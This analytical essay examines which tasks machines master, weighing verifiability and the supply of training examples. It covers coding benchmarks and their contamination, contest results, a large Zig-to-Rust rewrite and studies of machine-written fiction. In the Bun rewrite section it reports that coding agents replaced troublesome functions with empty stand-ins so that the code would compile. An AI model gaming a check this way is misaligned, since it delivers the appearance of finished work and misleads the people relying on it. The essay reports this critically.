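In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, uses the way developers make machines to predict which tasks the machines will take over. In the 1980s, he argues, the best way to guess this was to ask whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers now train neural networks to score well on some objective, so he thinks the better question is whether a machine can check the results. For this, he says, the machine must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one.

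Chess meets all three conditions fully. A coding exercise with tests nearly does, because the training system can restore the files, run thousands of attempts in parallel and count the tests each one passes. Karpathy expects machines to improve quickly on such tasks, perhaps surpassing the best experts, and to lag on creative and strategic work and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge with common sense.

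The tests do not check everything that matters in a program. In an April 2026 talk, summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy distinguished "vibe coding", which lets anyone produce software by describing what they want, from "agentic engineering", in which professionals use coding agents but maintain the quality of their earlier work. He told the professionals that they were still responsible for their software. We would expect this division of labour from his own predictor, since people are left largely with the work that no test covers.

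A story meets the first two conditions, because a model can write a thousand drafts of the same scene, but it fails the third. Karpathy lists time spent watching videos among the things that machines can optimise, and one could similarly reward a model for how long people go on reading. But this needs real readers for every attempt, which is slow, and it rewards a story for holding attention rather than for being good. Some readers nevertheless prefer some machine fiction to human work, which is evidence that verifiability isn't all that matters, since otherwise machine fiction should be far behind machine code. Karpathy mentions two other ways a model might improve, imitation and generalisation from other training, but he calls imitation a weaker means and treats generalisation as a matter of hope ("fingers crossed").

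Success at an easily checked task is also weaker evidence of general intelligence because it may reflect extensive practice, which is why Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice was less impressive than the one with 100.

### Closed domains and plentiful examples

Narayanan proposes that what matters most is whether a domain is closed, like chess, or open. He thinks researchers who expect machines to run companies or governments are generalising from chess to domains that lack its advantages. A machine cannot write millions of legal arguments and learn at once which are good. In medicine, it cannot go far beyond what doctors and scientists already know. These limits also apply to human lawyers and doctors, and they have nothing to do with evolution.

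A reader's comment under his essay argues that machine learning is easier to apply to video-game contests than to ordinary sport, because the game restricts what players can do, records every variable and produces more data. A closed domain and plentiful data are separate advantages. Go is as closed as chess, but machines played it badly until they could learn from huge numbers of games. Recognising objects in photographs is an open-ended problem, and machines became good at it once they had enough labelled pictures and fast enough chips. A closed domain helps mainly because it makes examples and feedback easy to get. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil similarly recommends forecasting from the supply of training data and how hard it is to obtain reward signals, as well as from comparisons with the brain.

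### Four tasks and five predictors

Applied to the four tasks that come up most often in this dispute, the predictors give these answers.

| Predictor | Chess | Code | Fiction | Household robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for people, so easy for machines | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Little help from evolution | Easy | Easy | Fairly easy | Hard |
| Cheap automatic checks | Easy | Easy where tests exist | Hard | Hard outside simulations |
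| Closed domain | Easy | Partly | Hard | Hard |
| Plentiful examples | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |

Machines mastered chess long ago, and they now write good code and fiction that some readers like. Household robotics has been slower. In 2026 Narayanan still treated clothes-folding robots as a future technology, though he warned that a breakthrough could come at any time, as it did in vision.

The popular paradox gets all four tasks right, but this is weak evidence for it, since people talk about these tasks because they are surprising. It also wrongly predicts that machines are good at forecasting stock prices. The supply of examples predicts the four tasks equally well and also explains why vision improved when it did. Together, the supply of examples and the ease of checking explain why machines mastered Go, which took them far more practice, later than chess. They also fit the difference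 between code, where models have both examples and checks, and fiction, where they have mainly examples. A robot has few of either, because no library of recorded hand movements compares to the written record, and somebody has to crumple the shirt again after each attempt.

On present evidence, the best predictor of a task's difficulty for machines is how many relevant examples and how much readily available feedback they have. The evolutionary account may still explain why robots need so many more examples than children do. But the evidence is thin, and everyone has chosen the cases after seeing the results.

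A better study would draw tasks at random from a broad list of things people do at work and at home, including dull tasks and ones that seem hopeless. Before anyone tested a machine, separate groups would rate each task on how much effort it feels like, how far the best person outperforms the median, how easily a machine could check the result, and how many examples exist. The researchers would publish these ratings, then test models and robots released afterwards, counting failures in the same way for people and machines. This would test how well each rating predicts machine performance on tasks its supporters had not picked.

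They would also have to decide what counts as one task. If the list has one entry for "writing" and fifty for kinds of puzzle, the result will mostly reflect the puzzles. In Wang and colleagues' data, the result can switch between positive and negative depending on how tasks are grouped. The most useful tasks would be those for which the predictors give different results, such as programming in a newly invented language, where a machine can check every answer but has no examples to learn from.

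## Are the programs recalled or worked out?

A program that passes its tests may be a copy of one in the model's training data, the one success among a thousand attempts, or the product of reasoning about what the program has to do. We often cannot tell which from the finished code. A machine that only copied or guessed would be much more like Deep Blue than like a good programmer, so we need evidence about how the model produced the program.

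### When "automatic programming" meant a compiler

Long before language models existed, people said that machines wrote programs. In the 1940s programmers punched their programs into paper tape for the computer to read. One early scheme for "automatic programming" let them write a short code such as CLA and left the punching to the machine. In the 1950s the term covered compilers, and it was apt because compilers saved a great deal of skilled work. Hardly anyone would use it for a compiler now.

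In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas remarked that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". He also pointed out that if the description we give the machine already describes an algorithm, then writing that description is writing a program.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automatic programming* describes a more ambitious use of the term from the 1970s, for a system that would start from a description of the problem, find an algorithm and prove it correct. A language model also starts from a description, often in ordinary English, but it normally doesn't prove that its program is correct. How much we can learn about the model from its program depends partly on how much of the solution was already in the description.

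### Recall, guess-and-test, and derivation

Suppose we want a program that reads a station's timetable and reports the largest number of trains in the station at once. A model that has seen this exercise can reproduce a stored answer. Otherwise, it can write many plausible programs, run them all and keep one that passes the tests, or it can derive the program from the requirements. The number of trains changes only when one arrives or leaves, so the program can sort these events by time, add 1 for each arrival, subtract 1 for each departure and report the highest total.

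Real programmers mix these methods. Someone may remember sorting events to solve a quite different problem, then work out how to apply that trick to trains. Nobody expects a good programmer to rediscover sorting, so remembering a technique is much less suspicious than remembering the whole program.

Guess-and-test can do a lot with a little ability. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of being correct, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is

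$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an 87% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 100 |
| 0.02% | 2% | about 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | about 2 million |

So a model that is right once in fifty attempts can look fairly competent if we see only its successes. But the last row shows that guessing and testing helps little unless the model already narrows down what it tries.

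The attempts at a problem may also all fail for the same reason. Suppose the model has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the other half, because it misunderstands them every time. Its average chance is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each problem will now solve only about 49% of the problems.

OpenAI's Codex, an early language model for code, showed both effects in 2021. On 164 short exercises, it solved about 29% with one attempt at each and about 70% with 100. If it had had the same 29% chance on every exercise, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so its chance per attempt on some exercises must have been close to zero. Researchers still report results this way. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) calls pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes every test, the most widely adopted measure of correctness.

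DeepMind's AlphaCode took the method much further in 2022. For each contest problem it could generate up to a million programs, far more than any human contestant writes. It discarded nearly all of them because they failed the examples in the problem statement, then grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted at most ten. Tabib and Deedar (2025) report in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* that its average ranking was in the top 54.3% of human contestants, slightly below the middle.

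Coding agents now use the errors from one attempt to guide the next, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts they need. Similarly, a combination lock with four wheels of ten digits may take 10,000 attempts to open if someone can only try whole combinations, but at most 40 if each wheel clicks when it is right.

Nogueira and colleagues found that two rounds of such feedback consistently made models' programs more correct, while showing the model a worked example beforehand hardly helped. To use an error message, a model has to connect it with a cause, which takes more than guessing. Some messages require little more, though, because they practically state the correction.

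### What the models remember

Recall is easiest to detect when a test uses published material. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 tasks from open-source projects written in Python. Each task is based on a software fault that one person reported and another fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests used to check it. But the original fixes are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data, so there is an obvious risk that this data contains the test problems or their answers, which is called contamination.

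OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up the test in February 2026. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of the fault report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Given only a task's identifying number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the report and the fix.

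A model that can recite an answer when questioned may still have worked the problem out when it took the test. Mistakes in the tests provide better evidence that models used their memories. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In one, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the software perfectly but chose another name would fail.

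A model that passes such a test has probably seen the answer, or something close to it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting called `edit_only` that was "maybe" added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. The tests required this setting, but the task description did not. The model seems to have remembered the project's release notes rather than the fix, and a human expert on the project might have done the same.

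These figures give a rough idea of how much recall contributed. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty. A model that solved every other task without any memory of the answers would have scored about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%, so a model could have reached it without recall. The 31 nearly impossible successes are evidence of recall, and they account for about six percentage points. Recall may also have helped with tasks whose tests were sound, but success on those tasks would not reveal it.

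OpenAI at first recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, this time because of faulty tasks rather than recall. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that require details missing from the task description, while others have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

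Models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Undemanding tests could account for most of those points, since OpenAI's human reviewers judged them the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. The model could have passed the rest from memory, or by guessing from how the project usually names things. A high score on this test therefore shows less than it seemed to about how the model solved the tasks.

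### Changing a familiar task

Another way to detect recall is to change a familiar task slightly. A model that works out its answers should do almost as well on the changed task, while one that relies on stored answers should do much worse.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, tried this with ciphers in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, yet OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely English sentences and only 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. It was evidently relying on what sentences usually look like, but not on that alone, because then it would hardly ever have decoded the unlikely ones.

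In the same year, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 on a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. A programmer can learn this change in a moment but may keep forgetting to apply it. GPT-4 did clearly worse than with ordinary Python, but better than it would have done by ignoring the change. Both studies found that the model, which is now more than three years old, worked partly from habit and partly by following a procedure.

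Rarely used languages provide a similar test, because models have fewer examples of them to recall. Nogueira and colleagues tested six small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025 on problems in five languages. The models generally did better in Python, C++ and Java than in C and Rust, and the smaller ones had particular trouble with Rust, for which less training material exists. We would expect this if the models relied on examples. However, C is one of the most widely used languages, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the results. C and Rust also make the programmer attend to details that Python handles automatically.

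The models also forgot to import the libraries they used, read past the end of lists, and chose methods far too slow for large inputs. An exact copy of a working program would have none of these faults. They look more like the mistakes of someone assembling a program from familiar parts without checking that the parts fit. By 2026 the strongest models were far better at Rust than these models were.

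### Problems that nobody had published

Programming contests, like the mathematics olympiad, use new problems each year, so a model can have a stored solution only if a problem leaks or closely resembles an older one. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils. The AtCoder finals in Japan bring together twelve of the world's best competitive programmers.

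The results below come from OpenAI's account of the ICPC, which Willison quotes; The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026); and Ginsburg's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026).

| Contest | Machine | Best human result | Help the machine had |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC finals, 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | Two OpenAI models wrote programs and one of them chose which to submit |
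| AtCoder finals, algorithm division, 2026 | 8,300 points, all 5 problems | 4,300 points | Software that let an OpenAI model use more computation during the contest; no internet |
| IOI, 2026 | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points | Specialised training, and a system built for this contest; the contestants' limits on time, internet and submissions |

Some of these problems were also too hard for every human contestant. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that Google's Gemini solved an ICPC problem that no team solved. Google DeepMind (2025) says that Gemini solved 10 of the 12 problems, which would have put it second. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved two AtCoder problems that none of the twelve finalists solved.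 If those problems had been reworded versions of old ones, some of the finalists would probably have recognised them.

Guess-and-test is harder to rule out. OpenAI says that its system's first submission was correct for 11 of the 12 ICPC problems. If each first submission had a 50% chance of being correct, a result at least this good would happen about once in 300 contests. Each would need about an 86% chance for such a result to be as likely as not. So the system wasn't using the contest's judge to sort good guesses from bad ones.

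The system could still have filtered candidate programs before submitting them, because the models wrote several and one model picked the best. Without the judge's tests, that model would have to tell a correct program from one that only looks correct, which takes some grasp of the problem. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission, and guess-and-test is quite plausible in that case. If nine independent attempts each had a 20% chance of being correct, at least one would succeed 87% of the time.

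The AtCoder results show a similar contrast. In tests on earlier contests, the system typically solved everything in under an hour, according to Borys Minaiev of OpenAI, and it solved three of the five problems here as quickly. It failed several times on the other two before solving one after about three hours and the last after even longer. Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, observed that the system no longer either finds the answer quickly or stays stuck. The late solutions suggest that it made some use of its failed attempts, though many fresh guesses can also lead to a late success.

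AtCoder has a second division in which contestants try to get the highest score they can on an open-ended task. OpenAI's system won that too, by so much that Psyho guessed people would need at least a few more days to match it. That result is weaker evidence that the system worked out its program, because the task is nearly ideal for guess-and-test. The system can check the score after each change to decide whether to keep it.

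Ginsburg measured how much the method adds. On the IOI 2025 problems, a fairly small model scored 130 points before specialised training on programming problems and 291 afterwards. With a procedure that repeatedly generated, evaluated and refined its programs, it scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. The procedure therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the total gain. The 2025 problems had been public for a year when the paper appeared, so the 2026 contest is safer evidence against recall. The model's training on 22,000 problems brings to mind the student in Sutskever's comparison who practised for 10,000 hours.

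### Half a million lines in eleven days

Contest programs are short, and the problem statement says exactly what they must do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job. Bun is software for running and packaging programs in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Mistakes in releasing memory had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler catches a large share of such mistakes, so Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate the whole program into Rust.

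The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner as the only engineer. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral judge, but outsiders can check that the translation is in use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the installed version.

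The models had a lot of help. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust ones, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. For every copy that wrote code, two others checked that code for errors, seeing only the change itself. Bun also had a test suite that makes over a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner watched the process throughout and changed the instructions when it went wrong.

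It went wrong several times. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, the models replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. This is a common weakness of guess-and-test, which accepts anything that passes the check, even if nobody wanted it. Sumner gave the reviewing copies a new rule to address this.

No Rust version of Bun existed for the models to remember, but they had the Zig version, which specified everything the program should do. By Parnas's standard, most of the programming was already done, and the job resembled a compiler's. But a compiler translates by fixed rules, and no fixed rule covers the whole of this translation. Rust requires programmers to make clear which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, and Zig code often leaves this unstated. The models had to trace how Bun used each piece to infer which part was responsible for it.

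Blind guessing could not have produced a program of this length, but the system relied heavily on feedback from the compiler and the tests. At its peak it wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of them worked at first. At one stage the compiler listed some 16,000 errors. Once the program ran, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Every test eventually passed, and Sumner did not skip or delete any.

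Users and developers have since found 19 new faults, all now corrected. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different in each. For example, one kind of check in Zig always runs the code inside it. Rust removes a similar-looking check from the version released to users, so a necessary step inside one of these checks stopped running. A translator who went by appearances would make this mistake, although people make it too.

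The reviewing copies also caught errors that weren't apparent from how the code looked. In one case, the new code compiled and looked reasonable, but it passed a piece of memory to a library and then released it immediately, although the library would need it a moment later. To see the problem, the reviewer had to follow what would happen after that line ran or recognise a well-known mistake.

### Answers that nobody had

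An open mathematical problem is a stronger test than a contest problem because nobody knows the answer when the machine begins. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that tries to solve such problems by writing programs. People supply a starting program and a way to score results. A language model proposes changes, the system scores each new version, and the model then builds on the best ones.

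AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dated from 1969. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

Recall might explain some of the matches but not the improvements. Guess-and-test can clearly explain the improvements, since that is how the system works. The language model proposed changes worth testing, which random changes almost never are.

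A machine writing a proof has no score to guide it from one attempt to the next, so success is better evidence that it reasoned its way to the answer. But someone first has to establish that the proof is new, and some of the announced solutions to Erdős's problems were not new.

### An experiment that would separate them

Recalling stored programs cannot explain the fresh contest problems, the Rust version of Bun or AlphaEvolve's improvements. Guess-and-test could explain AlphaEvolve, the open-ended AtCoder task, the last ICPC problem and perhaps half of the smaller model's gain on IOI 2025. Guess-and-test guided by error messages could also explain many of the repairs to Bun. It is a much less convincing explanation for the 11 ICPC problems that OpenAI's system solved on the first submission, unless the models wrote and rejected many programs before submitting.

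To find out, a team could wait until a developer has finished training a model, then invent a small programming language and write a manual for it. The team would write new tasks and describe each one fully, but would hide some tests from the model to check cases that the visible tests leave out. In the railway example, the description might state that a train leaving at noon makes room for one arriving at noon, but no visible test would include such a pair. In some runs the model would get one attempt and could not run any code, and in others it would get 100 independent attempts and could use the visible tests.

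| If the model mainly | One attempt | Visible tests after 100 attempts | Cases that only the hidden tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| recalls programs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| guesses and tests | Usually fails | Often passes | Often fails |
| derives programs | Usually passes | Nearly always passes | Usually passes |

Human programmers who are equally new to the language should do the same tasks, since they would make mistakes in it too. If switching from Python lowered a model's score no more than theirs, we could not attribute the drop to a lack of training examples. The team would also have to give the model only a few tasks at a time and keep the rest private, or the next model might train on them.

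Even then, a single attempt could contain many guesses, because current models reason at length before they answer and may consider and reject dozens of programs along the way. But a model that cannot run its programs has to predict what each one would do. If it does that accurately in a language that is new to it, it is doing much the same as a programmer who works through her ideas on paper.

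## What machine-written stories and poems show

No automatic test can determine whether a story is good, so the evidence about machine-written fiction comes from readers. How much we can learn from it depends on who the readers were, what they compared and how much of the machine's work they read.

### Lovelace's objection and a game for storytellers

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by their teachers.

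Part of Lovelace's objection does not fit language models. Nobody knows how to write instructions that make a computer produce a good story, and developers don't try. They train the model on text, and it writes sentences they did not plan. But one can still object that a model originates nothing because it takes everything from the stories in its training data.

Bringsjord turned the objection into a test, the "story game", which he describes in his MIT Technology Review essay. A computer and a master storyteller receive the same opening sentence. In his example, a man called Gregor wakes to find that his abdomen is as hard as a shell and his right arm has been replaced by a tentacle. Each player then writes a story, ideally with rich characters, unpredictable events and interesting language. The machine wins if a judge cannot tell which story it wrote. Bringsjord thought the machine would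 lose for centuries if the stories could be any length, so he limited them to fewer than 500 words to give the machine a chance.

His own program, Brutus.1, could not play even this version. He and his colleagues had spent seven years and about $750,000 on the project, but the program had no information about insect anatomy, so it could not have written about Gregor.

Bringsjord argued that more knowledge would not be enough, because the writer of a compelling story has to feel what it is like to be the characters. This requires consciousness, which he argued no machine will ever have. He concluded that first-rate storytelling, even at this length, would "always be the sole province of human masters".

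If a machine won the game, at least one of his premises would be false. Either the machine is conscious, or a writer can produce a compelling story without feeling what the characters feel. The second is easier to believe, because human authors have described grief and jealousy so often that a machine might learn which words convey them without feeling either. A win would therefore be weak evidence of consciousness, but we could still ask how much intelligence it takes to choose the words.

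### Two contests from 2024

*Pron vs Prompt* (2024), by Guillermo Marco and colleagues, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each supplied 30 film titles and wrote a synopsis for all 60. Critics and literary scholars rated Pron's synopses much higher. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

In the same year, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared ChatGPT's poems with those of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath. Non-expert readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. When they weren't told the author, they also rated the machine's poems higher on average. Porter and Machery suggested that the machine's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the poets' work for a sign that a machine had written incoherently.

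The two results are compatible because both the judges and the tasks differed. Experts compared GPT-4 with a living novelist and were unimpressed by GPT-4, while general readers chose the simpler of two kinds of poem. Researchers needed to show the same passages to both groups to separate the effect of the reader from that of the text.

### Trained writers against models that had studied one author

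For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. For each imitation, the writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage, based on one the author had written. The researchers paid $75 per imitation and set no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total.

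The machines competed in two ways. In the first, the researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. This is called prompting, and it does not change the model.

The second way was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected material. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose. They left out the passage that the contest was based on.

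The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages in pairs, one human and one machine-written, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. For quality, judges chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the closer imitation.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ for the machine's passage and $(1-p)/p$ for the human one. The study's odds ratio divides the first by the second:

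$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 1 means that readers had no preference. Because the ratio is the square of the odds, other ratios make preferences look stronger than they are. A ratio of 9 means that readers chose the machine's passage three times in four, and a ratio of 1/9 means one time in four. This formula converts the study's odds ratios into the percentages in the table.

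| Readers | Machine text | Style: odds ratio | Chose the machine | Quality: odds ratio | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Prompted | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

The trained writers clearly rejected the prompted text and clearly preferred the fine-tuned models' imitation of style. They only modestly preferred the fine-tuned models' quality (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%).

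General readers liked the machine's text in both conditions but hardly agreed about which passages were better. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08 for the prompted pairs and 0.12 for the fine-tuned pairs, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among the trained writers. The trained writers' choices therefore depended much more on the passages and less on the individual reader.

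Fine-tuning also removed habits that mark a text as machine-written. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers disliked the passages that Pangram rated most likely to be machine-written. The number of clichés explains only about a sixth of that effect.

The fine-tuned results rest on only 30 machine-written passages, one for each author, although each was compared with three human-written ones. Still, the machine won more than half of its comparisons on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28.

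*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) reports what look like stronger preferences. Experts favoured the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the machine's passage in 62% of the fine-tuned ones. However, these figures count majority votes among three judges, and voting exaggerates a preference. If three judges each have a 73% chance of choosing the human passage and decide independently, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time. The number of writers, the authors and the models are the same as before, and the passages appear to be, so this is a second analysis rather than an independent repetition.

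In new interviews with 21 of the writers, held after they had learned which passages came from machines, one realised that she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that she had passed over something more original. One general reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. People may therefore have preferred machine prose partly because it was easier to read.

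### How close this comes to Bringsjord's game

The passages were short enough for Bringsjord's story game, the judging was blind, and the competing human writers were good. But imitating a named author is a different task from making up a story, and the instructions already supplied most of what Bringsjord wanted to test.

For example, the instructions for imitating the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh describe a narrator who buys a television with a video recorder, tapes the news coverage of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and keeps watching a woman who leaps from the North Tower. The woman resembles the narrator's missing friend, and the narrator finds her beautiful. All of this comes from Moshfegh's novel. The writers and the machines only had to find words for it, whereas Bringsjord's players would have had to invent it from one sentence.

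An extract also doesn't need an ending, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that passages of this length may not reflect plot, structure or character development. The human writers were promising but mostly early in their careers, and they were imitating someone else's voice, whereas Bringsjord had in mind established masters, presumably writing in their own.

The winning conditions also differ. The machine wins the story game if the judge cannot tell the stories apart, but it wins in the study if readers prefer its passage. A reader could recognise the machine's work and still prefer it, or fail to recognise it and like it less.

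In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested something closer to invention, since nobody had to imitate a named author. They took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of internet users' responses to short prompts, and had five models write another 100. People rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who or what had written them.

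The machines' stories averaged 3.27 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The machines did reliably better on only two qualities, authenticity and the amount of detail. The human stories scored slightly higher for surprise (3.20 against 3.07), but that could also be due to chance. The result suggests that models can match hobbyists at short fiction, but we can't infer from it how they would do against professionals.

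Neither study ran a full version of the game, which would need both skilled rivals and an open plot. One supplied the plot, and the other had no skilled rivals. Even so, Bringsjord's "always" looks much too confident, because he did not expect machines to come this close.

### The case for imitation

People who think models merely imitate can accept all these results. They would say that a machine can win a comparison of two short texts by reworking what it has read, and that its limits show only when we read many of its texts together.

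Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. One set of prompts came from a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The other set contained 100 real user requests, including some for creative writing.

To compare two answers, the researchers had a program turn each into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is then

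$$d = 1 - \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their vectors. Two answers that point the same way have a distance of 0. For the unusual uses, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over the period. For the real requests it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. Each model answered each prompt only once, and they did not check whether the length or layout of the answers affected the distances. They also describe earlier work in which models took a test that involves naming words as unrelated to one another as possible. The word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists, though each list may look inventive to someone who has not seen the others.

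Repetition also shows in the sentences. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for common grammatical templates, such as an article and noun, then a verb, then another article with an adjective and a noun. They found at least one in 96.7% of 150 machine-written narratives and in 77.3% of the human ones. The machine texts also shared more exact phrases with text on the web than the human ones did. However, the machine texts came from a collection published in 2024. Most human narratives also contained a template, so finding one is weak evidence of who wrote a story.

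The way developers train models to write fiction might make the sameness worse. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, a language model also rated the stories. It gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, and its ratings of how surprising the human stories were had almost no relation to people's ratings. Developers who use a model's judgment as the reward for writing fiction, as in POLARIS, could therefore be training models towards a familiar style and away from surprise. This is a plausible cause of the sameness, but none of these studies tested it.

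The similarity among machine-written stories weakens the evidence from blind comparisons, because a machine with only one good story could win every comparison. Whether it also shows a lack of intelligence is less clear. A novelist asked the same question a hundred times, with her memory erased after each answer, would probably repeat herself too. Models look especially uniform when many of their answers are compared with answers from many different people, because models learn from overlapping collections of text and people lead different lives.

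By Chollet's standard, the machine's win is also less impressive because it had so much extra experience. The trained writers came to prefer its writing only after it had been fine-tuned on everything the author had published. The human writers had 20 passages and whatever they happened to have read. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompts.

However, the machine did not simply copy. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that its passages did not reproduce text from the training material, and found little overlap with the author's own version of the scene. They had also kept that version out of the fine-tuning data, although it may well have been in GPT-4o's original training data. If the machine worked mainly by looking up suitable phrases, we might expect better imitations of authors with more published text, but the study did not find this.

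Human writers also learn by imitation. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the novelist Benjamin Nugent, who said he spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. Saunders, who teaches creative writing, says his students arrive imitating other writers. Imitation at this level takes skill, whether a person or a machine does it. It is still unclear whether a machine can go on to develop a style of its own, as Nugent presumably hoped to do.

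The third argument is that readers supply the meaning themselves. In 1966, Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. The "ELIZA effect," named after it, is the tendency to read more understanding into a machine's words than it took to produce them.

Fiction leaves readers much to fill in from their own experience. In the fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson, the narrator says of a companion who has vanished that "her absence was a thing so full of longing it became a presence". One expert reader singled out the sentence for its rhythm. A reader who has lost someone may also find meaning in it that comes entirely from her own memory.

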